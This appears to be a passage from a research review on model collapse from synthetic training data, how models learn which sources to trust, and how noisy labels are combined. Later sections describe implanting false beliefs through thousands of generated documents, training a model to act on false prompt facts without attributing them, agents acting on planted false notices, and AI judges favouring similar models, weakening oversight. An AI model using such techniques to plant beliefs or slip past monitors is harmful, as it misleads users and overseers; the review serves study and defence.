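The formula assumes that each model copies errors in proportion to how often they occur in its data. A student model that corrects some of its teacher's errors, as in weak-to-strong generalization, would make fewer errors than the formula predicts.

### Replacing data or adding to them

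The all-synthetic case assumes that each generation's output replaces the earlier data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that new data are usually added to the old data. They trained language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of stories at a kindergarten reading level. Each model wrote a new collection of the same size, and the researchers trained the next model from scratch, either on that collection alone or on all the collections so far, including the original.

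The models' loss on test stories rose with every generation when new stories replaced old ones, but stayed the same or fell when the stories accumulated. Accumulation also gives later models more data, so the researchers tested replacement with synthetic collections that grew at the same rate. Performance still declined, though more slowly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data were synthetic, although they came from outside the loop.

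In a similar experiment with an image model trained on photographs of faces, the error still rose when data accumulated, but much more slowly than when data was replaced. Replacement eventually produced nearly identical faces. With accumulation, the faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include details such as glasses. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also mention an earlier study, with a different kind of model and a much smaller dataset, in which quality fell quickly even though the data accumulated.

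Estimating an average shows why accumulating data helps. Suppose each generation estimates an average, then produces a new batch of data centred on its estimate, and the sampling error of one batch has a variance of 1. If each batch replaces the last, every round adds 1 to the variance of the estimate. If the batches accumulate, the kth batch makes up 1/k of the data, so its sampling error adds only 1/k² to the variance.

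| Variance of the estimate | 10 rounds | 100 rounds | 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each synthetic batch replaces the last | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Replacement with growing batches | 2.9 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Synthetic batches join the first, real one | 1.55 | 1.63 | 1.64 |
| All batches are real | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 |

The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded even as the share of real data approaches zero. But after 999 synthetic batches, the estimate is slightly worse than one made from the first batch alone, while the same amount of real data would have made it far more precise.

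Accumulation is less effective against systematic errors, because they do not average out. If every model in the earlier formula trained on all the data so far and still added 1 percentage point of new errors, the error rate would be 10.2% after 100 generations and 12.5% after 1,000. The growth is very slow but has no limit. The slow rise in the face experiment is consistent with this, although random errors could also have contributed.

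The protection also depends on the model. In *When Models Don't Collapse*, Barzilai and Shamir (2025) analyse maximum likelihood estimation on accumulating data. They show that, under standard assumptions, collapse does not occur even as the share of real data approaches zero, provided the batches are large enough. The required batch size grows only slowly with the number of rounds. But they also construct artificial models that would learn the true distribution from enough real data, yet collapse arbitrarily quickly once synthetic data are added.

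### Disagreement about what counts as collapse

Other researchers conclude that even a small synthetic share is harmful. Dohmatob and colleagues write in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that collapse "generally persists even when mixing real and synthetic data" unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero (quoted in Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, 2025).

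The earlier laboratory example shows how a small share of biased data can have a lasting effect. Suppose every reading has a variance of 1, and 1% of the readings come from an instrument that reads 1 too high. The average is then expected to be 0.01 too high, however many readings there are. With 10,000 readings, the expected squared error is 0.0001 from chance plus 0.0001 from the bias. With a million readings, the part due to chance almost disappears but the bias remains, so the total falls only by about half. Without the biased readings, it would fall to a hundredth.

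This is compatible with the results of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, who asked whether the error grows without limit from one generation to the next. Dohmatob and colleagues compared training on mixed data with training on real data alone. A model's error can stay bounded and still be larger than it would be with real data alone, as with the estimate whose variance is 1.64.

Schaeffer and colleagues examined 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse. Some define it as a rise in average error, whether slight, catastrophic or unlimited. Others define it as lost variety, lost rare cases or invented content, and one is based on how much a model benefits from additional data. In one image experiment, the error doubled by the fifth generation and then stopped rising. The original researchers called this collapse because the error had increased, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues cited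 the same result as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse.

The experiment with OPT-125m is similarly ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues read an earlier version of the paper as showing that perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. On that reading, perplexity stopped growing, but the later models did generate text that the first model would never have produced. Schaeffer was also a leading author of the accumulation study, so he is a party to the dispute he is reviewing.

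Schaeffer and colleagues argue that total collapse would take an extremely long time. In a simple model of repeated sampling, the expected number of generations until only one outcome remains is proportional to the amount of data. They estimate that, with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, developers could train trillions of models before noticing the start of total collapse.

This argument is much less reassuring about rare cases. Something that occurs only once on average in a dataset has about a 37% chance of being missing from the next random sample of the same size, however large the dataset is. More data can preserve rarer facts, but the rarest are always at risk if later models learn only from samples.

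### When nobody marks the synthetic data

Developers who collect text from the web often cannot tell which parts a model wrote. *Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives some new real data in every round but cannot separate it from the synthetic data. A fraction α of each new batch is synthetic.

They begin with the task of estimating an average, giving all the data equal weight. If α is below one half, the variance of the estimate falls roughly in proportion to 1/t over t rounds, the same rate as with real data. If α is above one half, it falls roughly in proportion to

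1/t^(2·(1 − α))

When 90% of each batch is synthetic, the learner needs about 32 times as many rounds, rather than twice as many, to halve the variance.

Giving the first batch more weight sometimes produces a lower variance than weighting all batches equally. If only the first batch contains real data, using it alone gives a variance of 1, compared with 1.64 under equal weights. Amin and colleagues prove that extra weight on the first batch also helps when α is close enough to 1. In their scheme, each later batch gets 1 − α times the weight of the first, which is a hundredth at α = 0.99.

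In classification, the standard training method, empirical risk minimization, can fail altogether. It chooses the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. If a question appears about once per batch of 100 examples, there is a 37% chance that the first batch does not contain it and the model has to guess. If the guess is wrong, a share α of all later labels for this question repeat the mistake.

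When α is above one half, the wrong labels tend to outnumber the correct ones by a growing margin. The chance that they take the lead immediately and never lose it is 2α − 1, or 80% when α is 0.9. In that case, the model never corrects its mistake, even though it keeps receiving correct labels from the real data.

The earlier formula did not predict this because it assumes that models repeat errors at the rate they occur in the training data. A classifier that gives the majority answer instead repeats an error every time once more than half of the labels for a question contain it. The total damage in this example is small because the question is rare, and the error that Amin and colleagues can prove to be permanent shrinks as the batches grow. However, rare cases like this one are the kind that early collapse threatens.

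Amin and colleagues also present two algorithms whose error approaches zero for any α below 1. The simpler one occasionally releases a model that answers at random, and trains only on data from the round that follows. The synthetic labels in that round contain only random errors, so the right answer is in the majority. At α = 0.9, for example, 10% of the labels are real and half of the other 90% are right by chance, so 55% are right. The algorithm learns slowly, and developers must occasionally release a useless model.

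The other algorithm compares every label with the answer the previous model would have given. If the two differ, the label must be real, since the previous model supplied all the synthetic ones. The algorithm uses these labels to learn where the previous model is wrong. It learns faster, but it has to know or estimate α. Amin and colleagues also ignore how much computation it needs. Their proofs for both algorithms assume that real labels are always correct, but a human label could differ from the previous model's answer because the rater made a mistake.

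### A single real data point

Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) show in *Lost in Retraining* that a tiny amount of real data prevents collapse in some simple models. The study covers exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the normal distribution and the toss of a biased coin. It has since appeared in *Physical Review Letters*, according to Gulf News' *As AI learns from AI, experts warn of model collapse*.

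A model of a coin consists of one number, p, the probability of heads. In each round, a program tosses the modelled coin M times and sets p to the share of heads. On average p does not change, but it drifts at random until it reaches 0 or 1. It then stays there, because a coin that always lands heads produces no tails to learn from. If p starts at 0.6, it has a 60% chance of ending at 1.

Suppose the program adds one toss of a real coin in every round. This toss pulls p about 1/M of the way towards its true value, while random drift adds a variance that is also proportional to 1/M. Since both effects shrink at the same rate, one real toss per round can prevent collapse however large M is, even though a single extra data point would ordinarily make almost no difference in a very large sample.

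For m real data points per round, Jangjoo and colleagues derive how often the model has each possible parameter value θ in the long run:

P(θ) ∝ exp(−2m·D(θ))

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the model. The formula holds for large M and implies that a model can avoid collapse and still be far from the real distribution. For a fair coin with one real toss per round, p is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. With 10 real tosses per round, p typically differs from 0.5 by about 0.11, and with 100 by about 0.035. Adding synthetic tosses does not reduce these errors.

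The model's estimates are worse for rare outcomes. If the real coin lands tails 10% of the time and the program adds one real toss per round, the model gives tails a probability below 1% almost half the time. The real tosses keep tails from disappearing for good, but they don't keep its estimated probability accurate.

Jangjoo and colleagues also show that a prior, or an equivalent penalty on extreme parameter values, can prevent collapse without any real data. But the model's long-run behaviour then depends only on the prior, so it loses what it learned from the original data. The prior they tried for the Poisson distribution did not prevent collapse, but a single real data point did.

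This does not show that one real document would protect a language model. Jangjoo and colleagues acknowledge that neural networks have far more parameters than this theory assumes. Gulf News reports that they are still investigating whether the principle holds for large systems.

### Checking and selecting synthetic data

The loops described so far pass on a model's output without checking it. Amin and colleagues note earlier findings that careful selection of synthetic data can reduce the risk of collapse or even lead to better models. The error formula shows how. Suppose all the training data after the first round are synthetic and each generation adds 1 percentage point of new errors, but a checker rejects half of the wrong examples and none of the right ones. The error rate then settles at about 2%, below the original source's 5%.

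The checker is now the trusted source, so its systematic errors matter most. If it always accepts half of the new errors, the error rate will rise by about half a percentage point per generation. A filter that uses gold answers, like Bansal and colleagues', is therefore safer than a checking model that shares the errors of the model that wrote the data.

Selection can also speed up the loss of rare cases if the checker rejects correct outputs because they are unusual. Suppose a filter removes everything more than two standard deviations from the mean of a normal distribution, which is less than 5% of the data. Each round then keeps only 77% of the variance, even with unlimited samples, and 8% is left after ten rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues found a similar effect with temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours probable words. When each generation's data replaced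 the last, error rose faster if the models wrote at a low temperature, which made their text more predictable.

Pandey, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Segmentation under Joint Nonstationarity*, train models to outline objects in images over a series of sessions, with few gold labels after the first. Mistakes in machine-made labels can carry over from one session to the next, so their system accepts such a label only if both the model is confident and the image features resemble the average features of that class in gold-labelled examples. They report that the system outperformed earlier methods, though it also included a new way of stabilising training.

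Gold labels can also help when there are too few to train on. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, study a single round in which a linear model trains only on a teacher's predictions. The student can be much worse than its teacher, but the right weighted combination of their predictions is almost always better than the teacher's alone. Unlabelled data is not enough to estimate the best weight, which may be negative, but a few gold-labelled examples are.

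Developers may also be able to change how models learn from synthetic data. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* that reduced the weight of words a model already predicts with great confidence. The models could reportedly be trained on more than 2.3 times as much synthetic data before showing signs of collapse. This method preserves variety but does not check accuracy. Liu and colleagues did almost the opposite to limit a teacher's errors, reducing the weight of labels to which the student assigned low probability. A model can assign the same low probability to a rare truth and a mistake, so a method that preserves rare truths may also preserve mistakes.

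### Deployed systems

There is little direct evidence about model collapse in deployed AI systems. Gulf News mentions technology writers who noticed AI search tools giving figures that only loosely matched the financial filings they were meant to summarise. Such errors could equally come from a faulty search or an ordinary misreading. Gulf News also cites Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in 2024 that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. This figure does not show how much of that text reached the web or passed developers' filters.

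Schaeffer and colleagues believe that developers of large models keep their old data, collect more for each new model and improve their filters. Under these conditions, they don't expect average error to rise catastrophically or grow without limit. They expect models to lose some rare data, but say it is unclear how much and how quickly. They also think synthetic data may change how much models benefit from larger datasets.

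Better average performance could hide losses of rare knowledge. Successive models differ in size, training methods and data, so a newer model may be more accurate overall but less accurate on an obscure subject. A clearer test would be to train two otherwise identical models on web text, one with the synthetic pages and one without, and compare their accuracy on rare facts as well as their average performance. This would require a reliable way to identify the synthetic pages.

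The theory suggests that collapse is most likely on subjects with few real documents and many synthetic ones. These conditions are close to those on the small-language websites Global Voices described, which are full of faulty machine translations.

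## Can a model learn which of its sources to trust?

A person who reads a website full of faulty translations can notice that its claims conflict with other sources and learn to trust it less. A language model might learn to do the same, because training rewards accurate prediction, and an encyclopaedia is usually more useful than an anonymous forum for predicting other documents. Ordinary training might turn an agnostic learner into a partly informed one, even if nobody labels the sources by quality.

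### Learning from a source's record

Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on Pythia, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They collected facts about 4,000 famous people and wrote six questions about each, covering gender, birth, death, region, occupation and nationality. They replaced most of the names with random aliases such as "xyz" so the model could not answer from memory. Separate statements, called definitions, linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra. Each definition began with a tag, a random six-character string with no prior meaning to the model.

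The experiment had three steps:

1. The researchers fine-tuned the model on definitions and on questions with answers. For 1,000 people, the definitions had a "reliable" tag and agreed with the answers, so if xyz was Cleopatra, xyz's occupation was "queen". For another 1,000, they had an "unreliable" tag and contradicted the answers. One alias was supposedly Socrates, for example, but the answers placed its owner in the United Kingdom.
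2. They fine-tuned the model again, this time only on definitions of new aliases, with 320 under each tag. Nothing in these data showed whether a definition was true.
3. They asked questions about the new aliases and counted an answer as correct if it fitted the definition.

The model answered questions more accurately about aliases defined under the reliable tag. It had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, but it made more use of those from the source with the better record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning because the first round of training changed how the model learned in the second, although nobody had designed it to.

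A source that is usually right also has more influence when it is wrong. In a variant of the experiment, each tag was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. When both tags were right half the time, the model ignored them. When the reliable tag was right for 95% of people and the unreliable tag for only 5%, false definitions under the reliable tag influenced the model more than true definitions under the unreliable one, even though the training questions contradicted the false definitions.

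### Why it happens, and how far it goes

One possible explanation is the direction of the weight updates. As in the two-weight model, training on one statement changes the answer to a related question only if both depend on the same weights. After the first round, Krasheninnikov and colleagues compared the update that a new definition would cause with the updates for the matching questions. The directions were more similar when the definition had the reliable tag, so learning it would also improve the answers to those questions. They could not establish why training makes the directions more similar.

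The model might instead store the tag that came with each alias and check it before answering. In the standard experiment, however, a simple classifier could not recover the tag from the model's activations while the model answered. The model therefore probably discounts a statement when learning it rather than when using it.

The effect was small and depended on the details of the experiment. It first became noticeable in Pythia models with about 1 billion parameters. It generally appeared only when the person's name came last in the definition, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". It also weakened when each weight update averaged over more examples, although the models then learned less well overall.

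The researchers also tested a third tag, which the model had not seen in the first round. When they asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model unexpectedly did better with this new tag than with the reliable one. On that test, the first round seems to have reduced the influence of both familiar tags, especially the unreliable one. When the researchers combined the two rounds into one, the model did better with the reliable tag than with the new one. They could not explain why the results differed.

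The same basic effect appeared in Llama 2, in a small language model trained from scratch and in an image classifier, so it is not specific to one model. But all the data were artificial, and each source had an unmistakable tag and a long, consistent record. Real websites have mixed records, and many of their claims appear nowhere else in the training data.

### Junk data and source markers

Poor data can harm a model even when it isn't false, because it takes up limited capacity that good data could use. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured this with invented biographies, each giving a person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work. They trained models from scratch and calculated how many bits of this information each model stored. When every fact appeared 100 times during training, the models stored about 1 bit per parameter.

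They then added junk until it made up seven-eighths of the training tokens. The junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other people, most of whom appeared once or not at all, so the model could learn almost nothing about them. In some runs, they also put a special token at the start of every useful biography, without any indication of what it meant. The table compares the amount of useful information stored with the amount stored when there was no junk.

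| Training data | Appearances of each useful fact | Length of training | Useful information stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No junk | 100 | 1× | 100% |
| Junk, no marker | 100 | 8× | as little as 5% |
| Junk, no marker | 300 | 24× | about 33% |
| Junk, no marker | 1,000 | 80× | about 77% |
| Junk, marker on useful data | 100 | 8× | about 50% |
| Junk, marker on useful data | 300 | 24× | 100% |

A model with 100 million parameters would store about 100 million bits without junk, as few as 5 million with junk, and about 50 million with junk and a marker. The model had to discover for itself that the marked text was worth learning. This is close to what an informed learner does, but even with the marker, the model needed three times as many repetitions to make up for the junk.

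Junk did no harm when it repeated facts about the same 1,000 people, probably because the model soon learned those facts. Text that a model already predicts well hardly changes its weights, whereas biographies of people who never reappear keep moving them in new directions.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that developers could get a similar benefit by putting the web address at the start of each document. Their experiment supports this only in part, because it used a single marker that perfectly separated useful text from junk. The marker helped the model find facts it could learn, but the experiment didn't test whether a marker can help a model tell accurate text from inaccurate text, because all the biographies were equally accurate by design.

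### Markers in real pretraining data

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) traces the idea of marking sources to CTRL, a 2019 language model whose training documents began with codes for their source. Users could put a code in the prompt to get text in the style of that source. Developers later labelled text with measures of its quality and prompted for high-quality text in the same way. A model trained like this may learn poor text as thoroughly as good text, but it can keep the two separate when it writes.

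*URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) tested web addresses on a larger scale. A model trained on 60 billion tokens, with each document preceded by its address, matched the average score over nine tasks of a model trained on 100 billion tokens without addresses. Adding labels for topic and format, or a score for each document's educational quality, made no noticeable difference.

It is doubtful that web addresses help by letting the model discount poor sources, because quality scores, which measure quality directly, should then have helped too, and they did not. A web address may instead supply information that the text lacks, such as who published it and for which readers, whereas a model can often judge educational quality from the text alone. The nine tasks measured general ability, not whether the model became less likely to repeat an unreliable site's errors.

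Markers can also make a model worse at working without them. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages in which the researchers controlled every hidden property of the text. Models trained with markers were worse than models trained without them at inferring the kind of text from a short prompt with no marker, but did about as well when the prompt was longer. A model that always sees the source's marker gets less practice at recognising the source from a few words, which it has to do when a user's prompt contains no marker.

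### Statements marked as false

A developer could go further and state in the training text that a claim is false. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) studied what makes a model accept false claims, such as that professionals bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each claim, a language model wrote 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers. The researchers fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on these documents mixed with ordinary web pages. The fine-tuned model used most of the false claims in related tasks and defended them when another model argued against them.

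Documents labelled as false still made the model more likely to accept their claims, although the labels weakened the effect. The way training works probably explains part of this. If a document warns that a claim is false and then says to bake a cake at 450°F, training still makes "450" more probable after words about baking cakes. The model could learn to raise that probability only after a warning, but nothing in the document penalises it for raising the probability elsewhere too.

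Krasheninnikov and colleagues got a similar result when they skipped the first round of training and replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not". The model took up the "is" statements better when asked who an alias referred to, but not when asked about facts such as the person's country.

The apparent authority of the documents had little effect on whether the model accepted their claims. Slocum and colleagues rewrote the documents to cite well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the model accepted the claims about equally often. Replacing technical language with everyday words reduced acceptance on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear. Acceptance depended much more on whether the documents stated the claim directly and agreed with one another.

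This is consistent with the experiment with random tags, where the training data repeatedly showed that one source was wrong. In the experiment by Slocum and colleagues, every fine-tuning document supported the false claim, and the names used had no record of accuracy in those data. A respectable name alone apparently has little effect on a model in training, but agreement among thousands of documents has a strong effect, even if a single program wrote them all.

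The model's knowledge from pretraining protected it from false claims better than the source did. Claims that contradicted basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity, were harder to implant and easier to dislodge. Across 24 false claims, the probability that the original model gave to the false answer explained about 60% of the variation in how successfully the claims were implanted on most tests. This protection is weakest for obscure subjects, where the model has learned little that could contradict a false claim.

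After training, the researchers warned the model that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. Its acceptance of the false claims fell only slightly.

### Judging sources in a prompt

When a model reads a document in a prompt instead of training on it, its weights don't change, and the source's name is still available while it writes its answer. This should make it easier for the model to take the source into account. When Krasheninnikov and colleagues put each definition directly in front of its question, the model learned to rely on definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable one.

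Outside such constructed tasks, models do much worse. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, tested 13 models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5, in nearly 670,000 trials. In each trial, they asked a question with a numerical answer, told the model what answer a certain news outlet had given, and asked again. The outlet's answer was the true answer multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. Published reliability ratings existed for all 132 outlets, which varied widely in popularity.

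The researchers defined two measures. Source discernment is the correlation between an outlet's reliability and how far the model moves its answer. Truth discernment is the correlation between the size of that movement and the improvement that the claim offers:

improvement = |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

Suppose the truth is 60 and the model first answers 50. Adopting a claim of 60 would reduce its error by 10, while adopting a claim of 30 would increase it by 20, so the model should move further in response to the claim of 60.

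The models scored near chance on both measures. They changed their answers about as much when a claim made the answer worse as when it made it better. An outlet's popularity affected them about twice as much as its reliability, though neither had much effect. Newer and larger models had better truth discernment but no better source discernment.

The models have some information about which outlets are reliable, since earlier studies cited by Ashkinaze and colleagues found that language models could reproduce human ratings of sources moderately well. In this experiment, however, the researchers assigned claims independently of the source, so reliable outlets gave wrong numbers as often as unreliable ones. Ignoring the source therefore did not make the models less accurate here, but it would make them less accurate wherever reliable outlets are right more often.

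Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, found a similar gap between rating sources and using the ratings. They had a language model write documents about invented institutions, crimes and disasters in the style of an encyclopaedia, a newspaper, internet forums, fan fiction and unattributed rants. They gave each document a web address or other label for its supposed source, and prompted the models they tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

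When an encyclopaedia gave an agency's budget as $11 billion and a piece of fan fiction gave $9.5 billion, models often chose the better source. But when only an untrustworthy document contained an answer, every model repeated the unreliable information in more than 35% of cases, and most did so almost every time, although the instructions allowed them to say "I don't know". All the models could correctly identify the better sources when asked separately.

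Models that reason in writing before they answer did better, apparently because they sometimes wrote down a judgement of the source and then followed it. Larger models in the same family were not consistently better than smaller ones. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used pairs of real news articles, and the models generally did worse on these, perhaps because reliable and unreliable articles are written in similar styles. The models they tested, such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are no longer current.

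*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) found that 13 open-weight models favoured information from governments and newspapers over information from individuals and social media, but that repeating the less credible source's claim reversed this preference. Repetition adds no evidence if the copies all come from the same source.

### How far a hint should move an answer

In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) compared models' reactions to a stated opinion with the correct calculation. They gave three small reasoning models four-option multiple-choice questions and added that a professor, a friend or the user's dog thought a certain option was correct. They measured the effect in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model chooses that option.

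Suppose a source is right with probability r and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. Bayes' rule then says that its hint should change the log-odds by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

If the model initially gives one of four options a probability of 40%, a hint for that option from a source that is right 70% of the time should raise the probability to 82%. A source that is right 25% of the time does no better than guessing, so its hint should change nothing. If the source is right 10% of the time, its hint is evidence against the option, and the probability should fall to 18%.

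The professor's hints had the largest effect, but the dog's hints raised the probability of the suggested option about as much as the friend's did. Two of the models moved substantially towards the hint even when the prompt said the source was right 25% of the time or never. Hints of the form "the answer is not X" lowered the probability of X, so the models could respond to negative evidence when the prompt stated it directly. Explicit warnings not to trust the source reduced its influence but didn't remove it. These models had only 2 to 3 billion parameters, and larger ones may respond differently.

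Training that rewards agreement could produce this behaviour. If a model earns a reward R for following a hint, and a penalty with weight β discourages it from moving away from the starting model, its best strategy in theory is to add R/β to the log-odds of the suggested option, regardless of the source's accuracy. Guo and colleagues trained a small network this way, with equal rewards for following an informative source and a useless one. It learned to follow both, but followed the informative one more. They lacked the training records to check whether the same had happened in the language models.

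Developers can also deliberately train a model to accept any claim from a particular source. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on documents that followed from facts in a marked part of the prompt. Most of these facts were false. They then put new false facts there and counted how often the model acted on them without mentioning where they came from. The rate rose from 9% before training to 86% after training on 10,000 facts. The original model often acted on the false facts too, but it usually attributed them to the prompt. Part of the rise therefore came from the model dropping this attribution, which had been a useful warning to the user.

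Ashkinaze and colleagues found that simple instructions, such as telling a model to rate a source's reliability before answering, improved discernment. However, *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that models using software tools in simulated tasks sometimes acted on false notices that they had explicitly rated as untrustworthy. Warning the models in advance only partly protected them. When the models had to rate each notice first, fine-tuning reduced harmful actions on attacks absent from the training data, but its effectiveness and its interference with legitimate tasks varied between models.

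## How should reliable and unreliable sources be combined?

Instead of relying on a model to learn which sources are reliable, developers can estimate each source's reliability, remove doubtful labels, train less on poor sources, save the best data for a particular stage of training, or use a few gold labels to correct the rest. Precision weighting requires an analyst to know in advance how noisy each source is, and cut posteriors require knowing which source to trust. With training data, developers usually have to find this out, and every method of doing so makes an assumption about errors, and that assumption may be false.

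### Estimating reliability from agreement

In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed a way to estimate raters' error rates without any gold labels. Their model assumes that every question has a true answer, y, which nobody observes. Each rater j has a fixed probability, Pⱼ(l | y), of giving the label l when the true answer is y. Once the true answer is fixed, the raters make their mistakes independently of each other. If π(y) is the share of questions with the true answer y, the probability that three raters give the labels l₁, l₂ and l₃ is

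P(l₁, l₂, l₃) = Σ_y π(y) · P₁(l₁ | y) · P₂(l₂ | y) · P₃(l₃ | y)

A program searches for the raters' error rates that make all the observed labels most probable. It usually starts from the majority answers, then alternates between estimating each rater's error rates from the current answers and recalculating the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the raters who seem more accurate.

For yes-or-no questions, a little algebra gives the same result. Suppose "yes" and "no" are equally common and each rater is equally accurate on both. Let c = 2p − 1, where p is a rater's accuracy, so that c is 0 for a rater who guesses and 1 for one who is always right. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, which gives

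2 × (agreement rate of A and B) − 1 = c_A · c_B

Suppose A and B agree on 66% of questions, A and C on 58%, and B and C on 54%. The products c_A c_B, c_A c_C and c_B c_C are then 0.32, 0.16 and 0.08. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives c_A² = 0.64, so c_A is 0.8 and A is 90% accurate. The same calculation gives 70% for B and 60% for C. The agreement rates would be the same if each rater were wrong as often as they are now right, so the method must also assume that most raters do better than chance.

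These estimates are useful because a majority vote among the three raters is right only 83% of the time. Under the Dawid–Skene model, each vote counts in proportion to ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 2.2 for A, 0.85 for B and 0.41 for C. A outweighs B and C together, so the combined answer is right 90% of the time.

The method gives wrong estimates when raters share errors. Suppose A is still 90% accurate and independent of the others, but B and C are two similar language models. Each is 70% accurate, and they agree on 90% of questions because they make many of the same mistakes. A agrees with each of them on 66% of questions. The calculation now gives an accuracy of 68% for A and 95% for each of B and C.

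The combined answer follows B and C whenever they agree, and its accuracy falls to 74%. When A disagrees with both, the model gives their shared answer a probability above 99%, although that answer is right in only 22% of these cases. Collecting more questions would not reveal the problem, because the model's incorrect accuracy estimates fit the data perfectly. Adding a fourth, independent rater would reveal that some pair shares errors, because four accuracies cannot reproduce all six agreement rates. But the agreement rates alone would not show whether that pair was B and C or A and the new rater.

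Dawid–Skene can also do worse than majority voting when the labels come from real labelling rules. In *Training Subset Selection for Weak Supervision* (2022), Lang, Vijayaraghavan and Sontag compared five label models, which are programs that merge several noisy labels into one. The labels came mostly from simple rules, such as marking a review positive if it contains "good". The language model RoBERTa was less accurate when trained on Dawid–Skene labels than on majority votes for six of seven text datasets. On one dataset, where the task was to sort questions by type, its accuracy was 51% with Dawid–Skene and 68% with majority votes. The experiment does not establish the cause, but rules based on related keywords are unlikely to make independent mistakes.

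### Models that make the same mistakes

Language models are especially likely to share errors because developers train them on much of the same text. The nine judges that were worth about two independent votes are one example. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a measure of how similar two models' mistakes are:

similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

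Chance agreement is how often two models would agree if they had the same accuracies but answered independently. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly and otherwise pick a wrong option at random. By chance, they would both be right on 64% of questions and pick the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3 = 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80% of questions, their similarity is (0.80 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability that each model gives to every option.

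The researchers then had 9 models judge 39 models' written answers to difficult questions, without showing them the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more similar to them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from its own family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. But Qwen2.5-7B scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions, with 41% compared to 51% for Llama-3.1-70B.

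Some of this link is expected, because accurate models resemble accurate judges. But after the researchers controlled for the accuracy of the model being judged, the link remained for every judge, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. Stopping models from judging their own answers is therefore not enough to remove the bias.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, students also gained less from a teacher's weak labels on tasks where the two made similar mistakes. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy between teacher and student.

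A teacher can even have knowledge that the student would not learn from gold labels. The students averaged 75.1% before training and gained 7.4 points from the weak labels and 11.2 from gold labels. The paper estimates that a student could gain 14.1 points by combining what gold labels bring out in it with all of the teacher's knowledge. On questions where the teacher was right and the gold-trained student was wrong, the weakly trained student was right 42% of the time. Chance differences between two training runs may explain part of this, but the result suggests that PGR can understate what is possible because it takes the gold-trained student as the ceiling.

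The paper also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. If this trend has continued, choosing judges from several companies will protect less against shared mistakes than it used to. However, the models date from 2024 or earlier, the similarity measure works only for questions with fixed options, and the results are correlations. Nobody has made a model less similar to its judge without changing its ability and then checked whether the judge scored it lower.

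### Keeping only the cleaner labels

A developer who doesn't know which source is better may still be able to identify labels that look doubtful. Lang and colleagues tested a filter called the cut statistic, which compares each label with those of similar examples. A pretrained language model turns each text into a list of numbers, and the filter finds the 20 or so texts whose numbers are closest. It counts how many of these neighbours have a different label, giving closer neighbours more weight.

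The program compares this count with what chance would produce. Suppose 60% of all labels are positive. If labels were scattered at random, a positive example with 20 equally close neighbours would have 8 negative ones on average, with a standard deviation of about 2.2. An example with only 2 negative neighbours is 2.7 standard deviations below the average, so its label looks reliable. One with 12 is 1.8 standard deviations above the average. The program ranks all the examples this way, from most to least reliable-looking, and keeps a chosen share from the top.

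Lang and colleagues tested filtering in 70 comparisons, covering every combination of five label models, seven text datasets and two student models. Filtering improved the student in 61 of them and raised accuracy by 3.65 points on average and by about 19 points at most. They used gold labels to decide what share of the data to keep, but 100 gold labels were usually enough. Keeping a fixed 60% without any gold labels still gave a median gain of 1.7 points.

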